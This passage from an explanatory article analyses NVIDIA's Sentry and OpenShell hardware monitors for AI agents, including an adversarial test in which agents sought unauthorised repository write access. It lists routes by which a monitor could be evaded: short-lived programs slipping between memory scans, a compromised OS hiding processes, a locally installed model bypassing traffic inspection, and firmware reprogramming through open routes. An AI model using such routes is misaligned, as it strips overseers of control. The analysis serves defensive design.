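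The system has two layers. OpenShell is open-source software that runs each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files, networks and other programs. Sentry is a second monitor that runs on BlueField-4, a data processing unit (DPU), which is a network card with its own processor cores and operating system. In October, NVIDIA combined the two layers in the OpenShell Reference Architecture. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026), the design is already available. The models run on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems and the agents run on its Vera CPUs.

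NVIDIA (2026) explains that BlueField-4 sits on the server's only path to the model, so an agent can't bypass it. A program called DOCA Tower ends the agent's encrypted connection, reads the request and checks it against a set of rules before passing it on. It also inspects the replies. Specialised AI models can classify the messages too, either before or while they are being delivered. Classifying them during delivery avoids delaying the agent, but a harmful message may arrive before the classifier reacts.

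A second program, DOCA Argus, watches what the agent does on the server. The card uses direct memory access to read parts of the server's memory, without running any software on the server. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* explains that Argus first identifies the server's version of Linux, then uses a memory map for that version to find the lists of running programs, open files and network connections. It also calculates a hash, or digital fingerprint, for each program and can compare it with a list of approved software.

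This is stronger than asking the agent's own server for a report, but Argus still relies on lists that the server's operating system wrote. An attacker who controls the operating system may be able to alter them to hide a program. Argus also needs the server's startup settings to put the IOMMU in a mode that lets the card read memory directly. Sentry should therefore treat a failed memory read as a reason to isolate the server.

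Argus can also miss short events, because it scans memory at intervals that the operator sets. If it takes a quick reading every 100 milliseconds, a program that runs for 10 milliseconds has about a 10% chance of appearing in one. Shorter intervals would catch more of these programs but use more of the card's processing time and memory bandwidth.

### How fast it is and who has tested it

NVIDIA says that Sentry can isolate and stop an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to leave its sandbox. Neither Help Net Security nor Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports an independent test of this figure. The total response time also depends on how the violation is detected. The proxy can hold a request until it has checked it, so a forbidden request never reaches its destination. If only a memory scan can reveal the violation and scans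 are 500 milliseconds apart, a 5-millisecond isolation step could still finish more than half a second after the violation began.

NVIDIA also says that Sentry can let a system support up to 20% more agents, presumably because the card takes over security work from the CPUs. If so, the added capacity would offset some of the cost of the separate monitor.

NVIDIA ran the adversarial test that Biometric Update describes, and the test covered OpenShell, not Sentry. Over twelve sessions totaling nine hours, agents tried to get permission to write to a protected software repository. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one proposal that included this permission. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository.

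The result supports combining an AI reviewer with a fixed check, but it is weak evidence about how often both would fail. One error in 416 decisions is compatible with a true error rate of more than 1%. The wrongly approved proposal was also malformed, which may have made it easier for OpenShell to reject than a correctly written proposal with the same permission.

The technology site Hardwareluxx notes in *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* ("NVIDIA monitors NVIDIA") that Sentry's reliability depends on how well the operator sets the rules and whether the monitoring recognises harmful behaviour. A separate chip makes it harder for an agent to switch the monitor off, but it doesn't guarantee good rules or accurate detection.

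### What Sentry can't see

Sentry supervises agents on CPUs and their messages to the model, but not the arithmetic inside the GPU. Argus reports each GPU's model and serial number, which programs use it and how busy it is. A permitted training run and a forbidden one could keep the GPU equally busy, so these reports wouldn't distinguish them.

Much of the traffic between GPUs also bypasses the card. According to the technology integrator WWT, NVIDIA's direct links carry data between GPUs in a rack without crossing a DPU. Large training clusters that use InfiniBand, a high-speed network, send traffic between GPUs through other network cards, although Argus can still collect some information about it. Sentry therefore couldn't enforce a limit on training the way a flexHEG interlock would.

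Even an agent's queries to a model might bypass BlueField-4. If an agent managed to install a small open-weight model on its own CPU, it could query that model without sending anything across the network. Argus might detect the unapproved program, but there would be no traffic to inspect under the traffic rules.

### What the two chips still share

NVIDIA supplies the CPUs, the GPUs, the DPU and the monitoring software. A flaw in a design or development tool used for several of these products could therefore affect both the monitor and the hardware it supervises. Stolen firmware keys could do the same if those keys sign software for both chips.

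The two sides usually share the server's power as well. NVIDIA's *DOCA SDK Documentation* treats servers that control power to the DPU's slot and the CPUs separately as a special case. In such a server, the DPU can keep working while the CPUs are off. In an ordinary server, a power loss would stop both and could erase the monitor's latest records.

A monitor on a separate card can also depend on the server for resets. NVIDIA's instructions for the BlueField family allow a hard reset of the card only when every connected server has activated its PCIe reset signal. This protects servers that share a card from losing their network without warning. But if the card hangs and a compromised server doesn't activate its signal, an administrator may have to cut the power to recover the monitor.

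The server may also have some control over the card unless the operator removes that control. According to NVIDIA, an operator using BlueField's zero-trust mode can stop the server from replacing the card's firmware or using its debugging interface. If the operator leaves these routes open, the server could reprogram its monitor, even though the monitor runs on a separate card.

The operator writes the monitor's rules and owns both chips. This works for a bank restraining its own AI agents, because the bank has no reason to weaken its monitor, but not for enforcing a treaty that the operator may want to break. A regulator would then need its own keys for approving changes to the monitor's rules, and an enclosure to stop the operator from removing the card.

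### Comparing the three positions

The table compares typical designs, and an individual product may do better or worse in any row.

| | Same die | Stacked die | Separate chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Direct connections to counters, buses and sensors | Thousands of connections, but often to sensors inside the AI die | Traffic that leaves the chip, and any memory it can read |
| Latency | Nanoseconds for most signals | Nearly as short as on one die | Typically about a microsecond per memory read; NVIDIA claims milliseconds to isolate an agent |
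| Shared failure causes | Silicon, heat, package, manufacturer and usually the input supply | Heat, package and often part of the power path | Often the server's power, vendor and firmware keys |
| Tampering | Requires chip-level tools, but a malicious circuit on the die may bypass the monitor | Requires opening the package, but the AI die can falsify its sensor readings | Easier to disconnect or deceive unless an enclosure protects both chips |
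| Cost | Little extra silicon, but a new chip design | An estimated 3.75% to almost 60% more to manufacture | Another chip and its power, but often no change to the accelerator |
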